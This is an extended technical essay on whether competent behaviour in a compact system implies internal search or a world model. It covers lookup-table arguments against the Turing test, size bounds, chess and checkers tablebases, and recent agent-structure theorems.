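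McDermott wrote in 2013 that no program had come close to passing the Turing test, but some have since passed. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen 2025), judges talked for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the models were instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time and LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a model also passed in Finnish, with judges' final verdicts right in only 17 of 36 games.

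Shieber's formula therefore now applies to machines that exist. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they occupy about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, whose logarithm is 43. A table of that size would cover about nine words from the judge, who normally says far more than that in a five-minute conversation. *A tweak to the Turing test* (Pruss, 2024) proposes that the test require a machine's memory to be within an order of magnitude of a human's, which Pruss puts at about 10¹⁵ bits. Even at the top of that range, a table would cover only 11 words.

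### A minimum size for any table

Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, derives a limit for any program that turns input strings into output strings. Suppose a program gives the right output for every input a tester has checked. If it is a lookup table, it must store something that represents each of those inputs and outputs. It can save space by replacing long strings with short codes, as long as it is still clear where each code ends.

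Let *m* be the number of cells in the table, counting inputs and outputs separately, so that *m*/2 is the number of pairs. If string *i* fills *nᵢ* cells and its code is *lᵢ* bits long, the table takes up

*L* = Σ *nᵢlᵢ* bits.

Frequent strings should have short codes, but not every code can be short. A code of 1 bit uses up half of the available possibilities, a code of 2 bits uses up a quarter, and so on. This gives the Kraft–McMillan inequality,

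Σ 2^(−*lᵢ*) ≤ 1.

The shortest table leaves no possibilities unused, so its sum is exactly 1. Minimizing *L* under that condition makes 2^(−*lᵢ*) proportional to *nᵢ*. Since the *nᵢ* add up to *m*, it follows that 2^(−*lᵢ*) = *nᵢ*/*m*, and hence *lᵢ* = log₂(*m*/*nᵢ*). The smallest possible table therefore has length

*L*ₘᵢₙ = Σ *nᵢ* log₂(*m*/*nᵢ*) = *mH*,

where *H* is the entropy of the cells. Entropy here is the average number of bits that it takes to specify the contents of a cell.

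A table with four pairs has eight cells. If all eight strings are different, each needs log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the table takes 24 bits. If all four outputs are "yes", that string fills half of the cells and needs only 1 bit each time, so the total falls to 16. The actual program would be longer, because it also has to find entries and translate the codes back into strings. A program shorter than *L*ₘᵢₙ is not a table of this kind.

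Harwood's example is a million-bit program that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string it receives. The tester chooses inputs so that no string appears twice among the inputs and outputs. Each of a table's *m* cells then needs log₂ *m* bits, so the program is too short to be a table once *m* log₂ *m* exceeds 1,000,000. That happens at about 63,000 cells, or after about 31,500 correct answers.

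This bound holds even if the programmer knew every test question beforehand, because it counts only the pairs that the tester checked. But a tester would need about 87 billion pairs with no repeated strings to rule out a table the size of LLaMa-3.1-405B this way.

Unpredictable questions make it much easier to rule out a lookup table. Suppose the tester of the million-bit program picks strings of 100 random bits, of which there are about 10³⁰. By Harwood's formula, a million-bit table has room for about 31,500 of them. The chance that a random question is among them is about 1 in 4 × 10²⁵, so a single correct answer is almost enough. Shieber's method therefore needs only a few tests when the questions can be kept secret, while Harwood's needs many but works without secrecy.

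A table also takes less space if many inputs share an output, as Harwood notes, so a tester should ask questions with varied answers. When there are few possible inputs, a table may even be shorter than a program that computes the answers.

A table can also be smaller than the bound if the program uses the input itself as an address, as in noughts and crosses, because it then does not have to store the inputs. For example, a function might give "yes" for half of the numbers from 0 to 1,023 and "no" for the rest. A list of 1,024 bits in numerical order is enough to answer every question, but Harwood's formula gives a minimum of 13,312 bits. To rule out such a list, the tester must count only the outputs toward the minimum size, which roughly doubles the number of tests in the example with the thousand zeros.

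The argument from size doesn't apply to some tasks, because they have no pattern that a shorter program could exploit. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) considers networks that memorize which points of a graph are neighbors. For some simple graphs, a list of each point's neighbors takes about as many bits as a geometric arrangement that captures the same connections, or at most about twice as many. The size of a network that has learned such a graph is therefore weak evidence of which form of storage it uses.

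In every case the tester needs to know how big the program is, including everything it can consult. A small terminal may be connected to a large database, or to a person, as with Block's two-way radio. Shieber's limits from physics avoid this problem because they cover any store whose data could reach the machine in time. The much tighter limits for actual models apply only if someone can verify the number of parameters and cut the model off from other sources.

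### Memory-saving tricks

Block suggested that tricks such as a small vocabulary or an inattentive speaker might keep a table small enough to store while still covering an ordinary conversation.

Restricting the judge to a small vocabulary would help less than it seems to. Shieber's 5 bits per word already amount to only 32 equally likely choices for each word, because the earlier words make most continuations improbable. Limiting the judge to the 850 words of Basic English would not necessarily reduce that number by much. If it did halve the information per word, the table could cover twice as many words, which is 38 for the one-mile machine.

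A machine could save more storage by imitating someone who rambles on without listening, because many different conversations could then lead to the same stored replies. But the machine would keep no record of how those conversations differed, and a judge could exploit this by asking about something said earlier.

In McDermott's example of a more useful trick, the judge says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that," and later asks for the name. A complete table needs a separate branch for every possible name, although the branches are otherwise identical. A programmer can merge them into one by storing the name and inserting it into the reply when the judge asks for it. This makes the program smaller, but it no longer has a separate entry for each input.

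McDermott would not let defenders of Block's argument use such devices. He argues that a few of them would not shrink a tree of this size much, and that nobody has made a realistic proposal for shrinking it far enough without changing the whole approach. Shrinking it that far would require ordinary research in AI and computational linguistics on how to represent knowledge, how grammar and meaning interact, and how people move between topics. A program based on that research might pass the test, but it would no longer be the obviously trivial machine that Block's argument needs.

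This is a strong answer to Block, since the burden is on him to show that a program could be both compact and trivial. It is less useful for deciding whether a system searches. The program that remembers Pradeep's name recognizes a pattern of words, stores the name and copies it out later, but it never compares possible replies. Researchers could add thousands of such rules and produce a real achievement of AI research, and the program would still answer by heuristics, without a search procedure.

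A program too small to store every answer can still contain a table. Harwood discusses a function that takes the last digit of a number and squares it. A program can find the last digit by a rule and then read the square from a list of ten entries. It gives correct answers for infinitely many numbers, so no test of its size will classify it as a table, yet its last step is retrieval. Harwood counts it as a program that "actually computes the function", because the rule captures an important part of how the answer depends on the number. That is a reasonable use of the phrase, but the size bound only rules out a separate entry for every input. A program within the bound can still look up many intermediate results.

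### From "not a table" to "searches"

Ordinary arithmetic, like the rule of guessing halfway in the number game, gives right answers without any search. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, considers a book of rules for conversing in Chinese, which must handle sums. Choi concludes that a finite book must contain an algorithm for sums, because there are infinitely many of them. A test of limited length can contain only finitely many sums, so the conclusion also needs a limit on the size of the book. Such a limit is easy to supply, because numbers with up to 20 digits already form 10⁴⁰ pairs. The algorithm Choi has in mind adds digit by digit and carries where necessary. The rule determines the next digit at each step, so the program has no alternatives to evaluate.

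Some researchers would like to prove the much stronger result described in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. They hope to show that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably has a search process and a world model, meaning internal information from which the effects of actions can be predicted. Harwood describes the bound on tables as a "very weak" step toward results of this type. The bound uses behavior and a limit on size to rule out one structure.

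A comment on Harwood's post suggests an example that shows how much is still missing. A program that can check an answer but can't calculate one directly may try every possibility in turn. Harwood replied, mistakenly, that it could not check an answer without first calculating the right one. Suppose that a program receives two positive whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and must return the whole number *x* for which *ax* = *b*. One program divides *b* by *a*. Another multiplies *a* by 1, 2, 3 and so on until the result is *b*, so it checks each number without having first calculated the right answer.

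Of the program that tries numbers and the one that divides, only the first searches. Both are only a few lines long, and each correctly answers far more questions than a table of that length could hold. The search takes longer when *x* is large, but a programmer can make both programs take the same time to answer for numbers below some limit. A tester who knows the length of each program and checks thousands of its answers can then be sure that neither is a table, but will have learned nothing about which one searches.

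## The view that a table keeps the results of an earlier search

Limits on size rule out a complete table of conversation, but another reply to Block applies even if such a table could exist, because it concerns where the contents came from. The moves in a perfect noughts-and-crosses table are good because some person or program worked them out. On this view, a capable table does not prove that competence is possible without search, because the search happened earlier and the table stores its results.

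### Turning a program into a table

McDermott gives the most detailed argument of this kind, although his subject is intelligence. He begins with a program that accurately models the psychology of Block's Aunt Bertha. He claims only that cognitive science has to leave open the possibility of writing one. In its main loop, the program reads the judge's remark, works out a reply from its stored beliefs and updates those beliefs. McDermott then rewrites the program in small steps, none of which changes what it types.

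Compilers, the programs that prepare code to run on a machine, already use some of these steps to save time. In loop unrolling, a compiler writes out the body of a loop several times, so that the program checks less often whether to repeat it. McDermott adds a step he calls input anticipation, which gives the program a separate branch for every possible input. The input is known inside each branch, so a computer can do any calculation that depends on it beforehand and write in the result. Doing part of a program's work in advance like this is called partial evaluation.

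The guessing game with numbers from 1 to 7 is small enough to take through the whole process. The searching program looks like this:

```
possible = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7
repeat:
    guess = BEST(possible)
    print guess
    read answer; stop if it is "yes"
    remove the numbers that the answer rules out
```

BEST stands for the search described earlier, which scores every number on the list and returns the best guess. The list is always the same at the start, so a computer can run BEST on it in advance and get 4. Unrolling the first round and anticipating the answer gives a second version:

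```
print 4
read answer; stop if it is "yes"
if answer is "higher":
    possible = 5, 6, 7
    go to the loop
if answer is "lower":
    possible = 1, 2, 3
    go to the loop
```

Each branch now begins with a known list, so the computer can repeat the procedure there. After two more rounds, neither the loop nor BEST is left:

```
print 4
read answer; stop if it is "yes"
if answer is "higher":
    print 6
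    read answer; stop if it is "yes"
    if answer is "higher": print 7
    if answer is "lower": print 5
if answer is "lower":
    print 2
    read answer; stop if it is "yes"
    if answer is "higher": print 3
    if answer is "lower": print 1
```

This is the six-entry table for the same game, with the opening guess added and the entries written as conditions.

McDermott's program for Aunt Bertha is transformed in the same way, though with vastly more branches for each remark from the judge. The process ends because every exchange uses up some of the hour. If the program needs random numbers, the computer draws them in advance. The final version also has no separate store of beliefs. The original program might store the fact that Bertha's husband is called Herb and look it up when the judge asks for his name. In the final version, "Herb" is written into the reply on every branch where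 the judge asks.

### What disappears along the way

McDermott asks at which step the program stops being intelligent. Its abilities never change, and no step seems capable of destroying a mind. He concludes that the table has whatever mental states the original model had.

This gives some reason to doubt that the table is mindless, but arguments from small steps are weak. A man can go bald even though no single hair's loss made him bald. The argument is also in tension with McDermott's own rule against tables written by people. To defend that rule, he imagines an actor who answers the judge live as Aunt Bertha, then a crowd of actors who record replies to every possible next remark, then a larger crowd who stay two remarks ahead, and so on until the actors have recorded every reply beforehand. He concludes that however long the delay, the judge is still talking to the actors, so their table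 is only a channel for their thoughts. But a computer that fills in Aunt Bertha's replies by partial evaluation must run the model's reaction to each remark. If running the model produces thoughts, as he assumes, those thoughts occur while the computer is building the table. By his reasoning about the actors, the finished table would be a channel for those thoughts too. This is hard to reconcile with his description of the transformations as "perfectly mindless".

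The same question about search has a better answer, because we can count the candidates that each version of the guessing program scores.

| Version of the program | Guesses stored | Candidates scored in advance | Candidates scored at run time in the longest game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| First guess worked out | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| First two guesses worked out | 3 | 13 | 1 |
| All guesses worked out | 7 | 17 | 0 |

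In its longest game, the original program scores seven numbers for the first guess, three for the second and the one remaining number for the third. Storing the first guess in a table, then the second, then the third, reduces these run-time evaluations from 11 to 4, then 1, then 0. The last version certainly doesn't search, though it's debatable whether the version that scores a single remaining number does. The total work has gone up, because the computer had to prepare for answers that a player may never give.

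### Asking where a table came from

McDermott knows what produced his table because he started from the program. Someone who finds a finished table has to infer where it came from. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), short for "Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle" and "Giant Lookup Table", proposes a rule for this, which is to ask where the improbability of anything very improbable came from. If each of the six entries in the guessing table could be any number from 1 to 7, there are 117,649 possible tables, and only one of them always finds the number within three guesses. That table probably wasn't filled in at random, and luck can't explain a table that produces humanlike conversation.

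Yudkowsky thinks such a table most likely came from someone running a detailed specification of a human brain on every possible input and storing the outputs. The table would then output talk about consciousness for the same reason a cellphone does, because there is (or was) a conscious being at the other end. A philosopher might object that the table came from a huge bin holding every possible table. Yudkowsky would then look for the consciousness in whatever recognized the right table and picked it out. If the philosopher stipulates that the right table was picked by pure luck, the improbability comes from the stipulation. Yudkowsky thinks a table that really did arise by luck would not be conscious.

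In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, conjectured something similar about agents. If a program behaves like an agent, he suggested, there must be agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to our attention. His first definition of that architecture was a world model, a goal, and a search over possible outputs for one that the model predicts will reach the goal. A giant lookup table doesn't directly refute the conjecture, because finding a table that works may require a system with this architecture. The clause about our attention covers a program that prints every possible table, since someone still has to pick out the right one from its output.

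Block's accidental table is a logically possible exception, though too improbable to matter in practice. Ordinary tables are a stronger objection to the idea that every table depends on an earlier search. Yudkowsky's own first example is a table of 10,000 products, one for every pair of numbers up to 100, which a program can fill by multiplying, without any search. A programmer could also fill a table for noughts and crosses by applying the eight rules that never lose. A good table therefore keeps the results of earlier work, but that work may have been calculation or the use of heuristics.

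A defender of the conjecture can ask who discovered how to multiply, or who found the eight rules, and will eventually reach people who tried things out. The defender may have to go back further, to evolution. When a commenter raised the Sphex wasp, which responds to the same stimulus in the same way every time, Garrabrant said he would like his definition to cover evolution. Each such extension makes the conjecture harder to refute but less informative. If any process that leaves behind information about what works counts as search, then nearly everything that works has a search behind it, including the wasp. Garrabrant was aware of this problem. He called his question poorly specified, and mostly doubted that anyone could define the terms in a way that made the conjecture true, useful and faithful to the original idea.

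Even if a search did produce a particular table, that is a fact about the table's history, not about what it does at run time. Similarly, a bottle cap isn't an optimizer just because its designer searched for a good design. This distinction has practical consequences, which are easiest to see in tables that people use every day.

### Chess endgames

An endgame tablebase stores the result of every chess position with a given small number of pieces, counting the kings. A computer builds it by retrograde analysis, which works backward from checkmate. The computer goes through every arrangement of the chosen pieces and marks the checkmates. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. The computer applies these two rules until it can mark no more positions, and the remaining positions are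 draws.

For example, suppose White has a king on c6 and a queen on h7, and Black has only a king, on c8. (The letter gives the column and the number gives the row, counted from White's side.) If it is Black's turn, the king can go only to b8 or d8, and the queen then gives checkmate on b7 or d7. The computer has already marked both of the positions after Black's move as wins for White in one half-move, which is one move by one player. It therefore marks the original position as a loss for Black in two half-moves. Now suppose White's king is on c5 and it is White's turn. No move gives checkmate immediately, but moving the king to c6 reaches the position just marked, so this is a win in three half-moves. The procedure compares the same moves as minimax, but only once for each position, before anyone plays.

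Smaller tables have to come first, because a capture turns a seven-piece position into a six-piece one. In 2018 Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed a seven-piece set after five months of computation, partly on a machine with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory, as revoof reported in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Eight-piece tables are much harder to build. Pawns that reach the far side of the board turn into other pieces, so a table with several pawns also depends on many other eight-piece tables. Lichess' *Op1* (2026) describes how Marc Bourzutschky got round this by building a partial set, limited to positions in which a white and a black pawn block each other's path on the same column. Neither pawn can get past the other without a capture, which would lead to a seven-piece position whose result is already known. The set holds only 1.3% of all eight-piece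 positions, but about half of those reached in real games. According to Lichess, the full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

| Positions | Number | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, seven pieces | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 18.4 terabytes |
| Chess, eight pieces, with two opposed pawns | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | about 69 terabytes |
| Chess, all eight-piece positions | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | not built |

The seven-piece set uses only about 0.35 bits per position because each position serves as its own address, as in noughts and crosses, and the results compress well.

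Play from these tables is perfect in the sense that it never turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. In one seven-piece position, White needs 1,034 half-moves to force a winning capture against the best defense, ignoring the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. The program that chooses White's moves never looks beyond the next position, although an observer watching those moves might reasonably infer an enormous amount of look-ahead.

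The program still searches one move deep. The files hold results and distances, not moves, so it has to list its legal moves, look up the stored values for the position each one leads to, and choose the best. A programmer could remove even this search by storing the chosen move for each position, though specifying one of 30 legal moves takes about 5 bits before compression.

It took about thirty years to establish that only one of Black's moves on the 66th turn would draw in a famous game from the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. FinalGen, a program Pedro Pérez Romero wrote in 2012, was the first to settle the question. It generates its analysis from scratch for each new position, so it had to work out the answer after someone asked. Lichess confirmed the answer by looking it up in a table that already contained it.

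The fifty-move rule also shows that stored search results suit only the goal they were computed for. The seven-piece files store distances that take account of the rule. The new eight-piece files store the number of moves to checkmate, or to a winning capture or promotion, without regard to the rule. A player who always takes the shortest route by that measure can therefore run into a draw that a different route would have avoided. As with the table for noughts and crosses, a new goal would require computing new files, while a program that searches at run time would need only a new scoring rule.

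### Checkers

Most practical systems divide the work between storage and search. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. They estimated that a table of them all might take 10¹⁸ bytes, or a million terabytes, even with excellent compression. A search from the opening to the end of the game would visit about 10²¹ positions even under very favorable assumptions, which would take more than a lifetime.

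"Checkers Is Solved" used retrograde analysis to store the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer. There are 39 trillion of these positions, less than a ten-millionth of all those in the game, and their results fit into 237 gigabytes. Other programs searched forward from the opening until they reached stored positions. Players must capture when they can, so games reach these positions quickly, and the forward search needed to cover only about 10¹⁴ positions.

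The finished proof is also only partly a table. Saving every line of play down to the stored endgames would have required many tens of terabytes, which Schaeffer and colleagues did not have, so they kept only the top of the tree, about 10 million positions. If a user follows a line past that point, a program searches for the rest, taking about two minutes each time. The user gets stored results near the start of a game, a fresh search in the middle, and stored results again at the end. With larger disks, the team could have stored the middle as well. The user would then see the same moves and could detect the difference only from the shorter wait.

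### Training as an earlier search

Someone could find the perfect table for the guessing game by filling in tables at random and testing each until one always finds the number within three guesses. This person would be searching among whole tables, without ever considering whether 5 or 6 is the better guess after "higher".

Training a neural network resembles this, though it is far more efficient than trying settings at random. The training program measures the network's errors on a set of examples, calculates small changes to the parameters that should reduce those errors, makes the changes and repeats. Hubinger and colleagues treat this as a search through possible models for one that scores well. The result is a policy, as with the random tables, and the search that found it may never have compared alternative answers to any question.

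Training is a search, so every trained network has a search in its history. If skilled behavior is too improbable to arise without a search, training already meets that requirement, and the argument gives no further reason to expect the network to search at run time. The argument doesn't count against run-time search either, because a network that searches may score well on the training examples, and training could select it for that reason, much as programmers chose minimax because it plays well.

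People did some of the search behind what language models write. A mathematician may try dozens of approaches before finding a proof, but the published text usually contains only the one that worked. A network that has learned to reproduce the proof benefits from that search, which neither the network nor the training program carried out. Yudkowsky made a similar remark in 2008, that if a chatbot remixes what people have written about consciousness, the people who wrote the original text are conscious, whether or not the chatbot is.

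The comparison between networks and tablebases fails for new inputs. The makers of the seven-piece tables evaluated every seven-piece position, so each correct answer comes from a comparison that a computer made for that exact position. The tables contain no answers for nine-piece positions. Training evaluates a network only on its examples, yet a good network also gives good answers to questions that were not among those examples and that nobody had answered before. An earlier search can't have stored those answers individually. At most, it found something that produces them, which could be a set of heuristics, a world model or a search procedure.

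## The case that competence in a compact system implies internal structure

Some researchers expect that a network searches internally if it answers new questions well, because they think training favors search. Others try to prove from good behavior alone that a system has a particular internal structure.

### Why training might produce search

Hubinger and colleagues start from the work needed to find a good policy, measured in bits. Each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Reaching a given standard of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply them by tuning the model's response to each situation, or it can build a model that supplies some of them itself by working out a response when the situation arises.

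In their simplified model, a task consists of *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training has *P* bits to spend. Building a model that can apply *x* bits of search at run time costs *f*(*x*) of them, and training spreads the rest over the *N* situations. Each situation therefore receives

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x* bits.

As *N* grows, there is less tuning per situation, but run-time search doesn't shrink, because the model applies all of it to the situation at hand. Suppose *P* is 1,000 and each bit of run-time search requires 50 bits of training.

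| Number of situations | Bits for each if training only tunes responses | Bits for each if training only builds a search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that varied tasks favor search. They point to chess, Go and shogi, where the best programs of the time combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that every situation needs its own policy, which makes the only alternative to search something close to a table. But one heuristic can cover many situations, so training does not have to produce a separate policy for each. For example, guessing the halfway number works for any range, and dividing *b* by *a* solves every equation of the form *ax* = *b*. Hubinger and colleagues accept this for noughts and crosses, where simple rules give perfect play and training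 can succeed without producing a search. Variety therefore favors search only where no rule does about as well across all the situations.

They also argue that training tends to favor simple models, and that a search procedure can be a very short description of a complicated policy. If the solution to a maze passes 1,000 junctions with two exits each, listing the turns takes 1,000 bits, while a program that finds a path through any maze stays the same length however large the maze is. If training favors short programs strongly enough, a model trained on only one maze might be able to solve every maze.

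But the shortest adequate program may not search. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) gives the example of mazes without loops, where a walker can always get out by following the left wall. The walker enters and leaves dead ends but never compares routes, and its rule is very short.

Search also takes time. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that penalizing the length of the learned program would favor search, while penalizing its running time would favor heuristics worked out in advance during training. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it may never reach a search procedure that brings no benefit until most of its parts are in place. How much these factors raise or lower the likelihood of search in a given network depends on facts about training that nobody has measured well.

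### The agent structure problem

A theorem would support this case more strongly than an expectation does. The agent structure problem asks whether a system that behaves like an agent must be built like one, as in Garrabrant's conjecture. *Agent structure problem*, a short summary of the research, calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture" because nobody has yet stated it in precise mathematical terms.

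In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth considers systems that robustly steer distant parts of the world toward particular outcomes. The probability that such a system has a world model and a search process should approach 1 as, for example, the system gets larger. Wentworth does not accept a proof that the system merely behaves as if it had these parts, so most of the older theorems about rational choice do not qualify.

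Wentworth defines a search process as a part of the system that takes a problem from a fairly broad range, returns a solution, and exchanges almost no other information with the rest of the system. This definition is broader than one that requires listing possible actions and evaluating them. A component that solved many kinds of equations by fixed formulas could qualify, though it would never consider two answers to the same equation. Even a complete proof of Wentworth's claim might therefore leave open whether a system compares candidates.

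In a comment on the post, Alex Flint doubted that a capable agent needs separate parts. He described an agent that samples possible world models, adjusts its plan slightly to suit each one, gives more weight to models that fit the evidence, and repeats. It should eventually arrive at the same plan as an agent that first works out what the world is like and then plans. Yet it never stores a best guess about the world, and someone reading its code could have trouble identifying the model. Flint's agent needs more computation, and he thought it would be interesting to show that the most efficient version must separate modeling from planning.

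Altair imagines running every possible policy in a wide variety of environments and keeping only those that do well. Giant tables would pass this filter, so Altair also limits the length of each policy's description. In a long enough run, a complete table exceeds any such limit. The limit must not be too strict, since no ten-line program does well at everything, so Altair sets it no lower than the length of a program that really is an agent. Altair hopes to find a formula for the least agent structure a model must have, given its number of parameters, how long it ran and how well it did.

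The length limit excludes lookup tables for the same reason that Shieber's calculations do, but it allows the rule of following the left wall, which is short and successful. Altair relies on the variety of the environments to exclude rules of that kind, but nobody has proved that variety is enough. Altair says that a disproof would be as exciting as a proof.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

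In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) give a proof for one part of the structure, the world model. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A world model has to capture these transition probabilities.

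The agent receives a goal and then acts. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to depth *n*, the agent succeeds at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible policy would. They prove that an observer who knows only the agent's choices can then estimate every transition probability *p* with an error of at most

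√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

The method is to offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it 70% of the time, which the observer doesn't know. The observer tells the agent to press one of two buttons and then push the door ten times. The agent succeeds if it pressed red and the door opens at most *r* times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than *r* times. The observer repeats the request with different values of *r*.

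| *r* | Chance of success after red | Chance of success after blue | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | red |

The best agent switches from blue to red at 7, which it would do only if the door opened between about 65% and 74% of the time. More pushes narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late, which widens the range again.

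By the formula, an observer can estimate this probability to within 0.1 from an agent that is perfect up to depth 43, and to within 0.01 from one that is perfect up to depth 4,201. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the observer needs depth 85 to get within 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove separately that goals concerning only the next step reveal nothing about the probability, because the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

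They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, so none met the theorem's assumption. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, which suggests that good average performance is often enough.

The proof uses only the agent's choices, so a lookup table that makes the same choices also passes, as would anything else that makes them, whatever happens inside it. A finite table can even satisfy the assumption in full, because there are finitely many goals up to a given depth, and a table that covers long enough runs can get arbitrarily close to the best success rate on all of them.

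The table can be small if it covers only the bets that the proof uses. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 trials for each, the observer asks 100,000 questions, and each choice of button takes one bit to store. A second list of 380 entries gives the move to make from each state toward each destination. A machine that follows these two lists and performs the required action whenever it reaches its destination gives the best possible answer to every bet. It fits into a few tens of kilobytes, never compares two plans, and contains a world model in the sense of the theorem.

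The machine's maker could shrink it by storing only the value of *r* at which each series of answers switches. The machine would then be a lookup table of 2,000 numbers, and also an explicit world model, because each number is an estimate of a transition probability.

Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The result is still substantial, because it means that any generally competent agent for such an environment must contain accurate information about that environment, however the agent works.

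### Randomness, hidden states and partial knowledge

Real agents often choose partly at random and rarely see everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, provided *δ* is below one half. An agent that decided every bet by tossing a coin could have a *δ* of one half, and its bets would give no information about any world model it had.

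Cifuentes also finds simpler bets. The observer can ask the agent to bet either that the door will stay shut on one push or that it will open several times in a row. If each push has a 70% chance of opening the door, it stays shut with probability 0.30, opens three times running with probability 0.34 and opens four times running with probability 0.24. The best agent therefore bets on three openings but not on four, which places the true figure between 68% and 72%. This range is narrower than the one from ten pushes, and with these bets the error shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*.

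Cifuentes points out a strange consequence of extending the theorem to hidden states. Even if all states look identical to the agent, it can do as well as possible on these bets by choosing a button and then moving at random, since it will eventually take the right action in the right state often enough. It has to know the odds, but after the first step it has nothing to plan and may achieve the goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it would not need to know the hidden probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

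Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces competence on every goal with good average performance over a set of bets, and concludes that such performance requires memory. Suppose an agent passes one of two equally common signs and later reaches a junction that looks the same in either case. After one sign, the left exit is open 90% of the time, and after the other, 10%. An agent that keeps no trace of the sign must bet the same way both times and wins half its bets on average, while an agent that remembers wins 90%. To perform well on average, an agent's memory must therefore distinguish histories that call for confident but opposite bets.

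The theorem excludes agents that forget too much, but it allows agents to store more than they need. A table with a row for every complete history easily meets its condition because it keeps every history distinct. Nayebi also shows that simple bets do not always reveal what an agent expects. If the left exit is open 60% of the time after one history and 90% after another, the best bet in both cases is that it will be open. To distinguish the two expectations, the observer has to offer a choice between betting on the exit and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, such as 75%.

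An agent with a single goal needs to know much less. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent that collects rewards in an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, and chooses each action based only on the current state. Such an agent has *mⁿ* possible policies. If every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, each policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which policy is best conveys exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits about the environment. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment requires 1,900 separate probabilities.

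The simplest possible table, which lists one action for each state, has that same length, so it holds exactly the information the theorem requires. Because every policy is equally likely to be the best one, no compression can make these tables shorter on average. The argument from size therefore does not apply here, as with other tasks that have no pattern to exploit.

The remaining results concern agents that are good at some things and bad at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a deterministic agent is suboptimal and decides only from the current state and goal, no *δ* below 1 covers its failures on goals of every depth. They therefore test one transition at a time. Where the agent passes, they get a tighter guarantee than the original theorem, with a maximum error at depth 100 in their experiment of 0.67 percentage points instead of 5.31. However,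 their test needs an independent figure for the transition probability. They justify this requirement by proving that if an observer wrongly assumes an agent is competent, there is always a false model of the world in which its bad choices would have been good.

An observer may not be able to tell what even a competent agent expects in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a world model guides the agent and ask how much its behavior reveals about that model. One of their examples is a medical system that has learned exactly how often each of two treatments works. Some patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that both fit everything seen so far. For these patients, the first treatment works 20% of the time and the second 80% under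 one model, while the first works 80% of the time and the second 40% under the other. The system's past behavior therefore cannot show which treatment it will choose for them.

### Tables in a growing environment

None of these proofs excludes a table, because none of them limits what the agent can store. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* sets such a limit by keeping the policy fixed while the environment grows forever. A policy's score is the sum of its chances of success over all starting points and goals, and a policy is more robust if its score rises faster as the environment grows. A lookup table policy has finitely many entries, each for one combination of a goal and a history, and takes a default action when no entry matches.

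An agent is in a corridor with a door at one end. It can step toward the door or open it, and each new version of the environment adds a starting point one step further away. A table for the first 1,000 starting points succeeds from all of them. From further away, the agent just repeats a default action. If the default is to step, it reaches the door and never opens it, and if the default is to open, it never moves. The table's score therefore stops at 1,000, while the rule "open if at the door, otherwise step" succeeds from every starting point.

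The general proof works in the same way. The table lists only finitely many starting conditions, so in the long run its score cannot rise faster than that of a policy that always takes the default action. A policy whose score does rise faster in the long run than that of every constant policy is therefore not a lookup table policy. Now suppose that the policy runs on a finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine can give the same action for infinitely many inputs only by going round a loop. A robust policy does this for at least two actions, so its automaton must contain at least two distinct loops.

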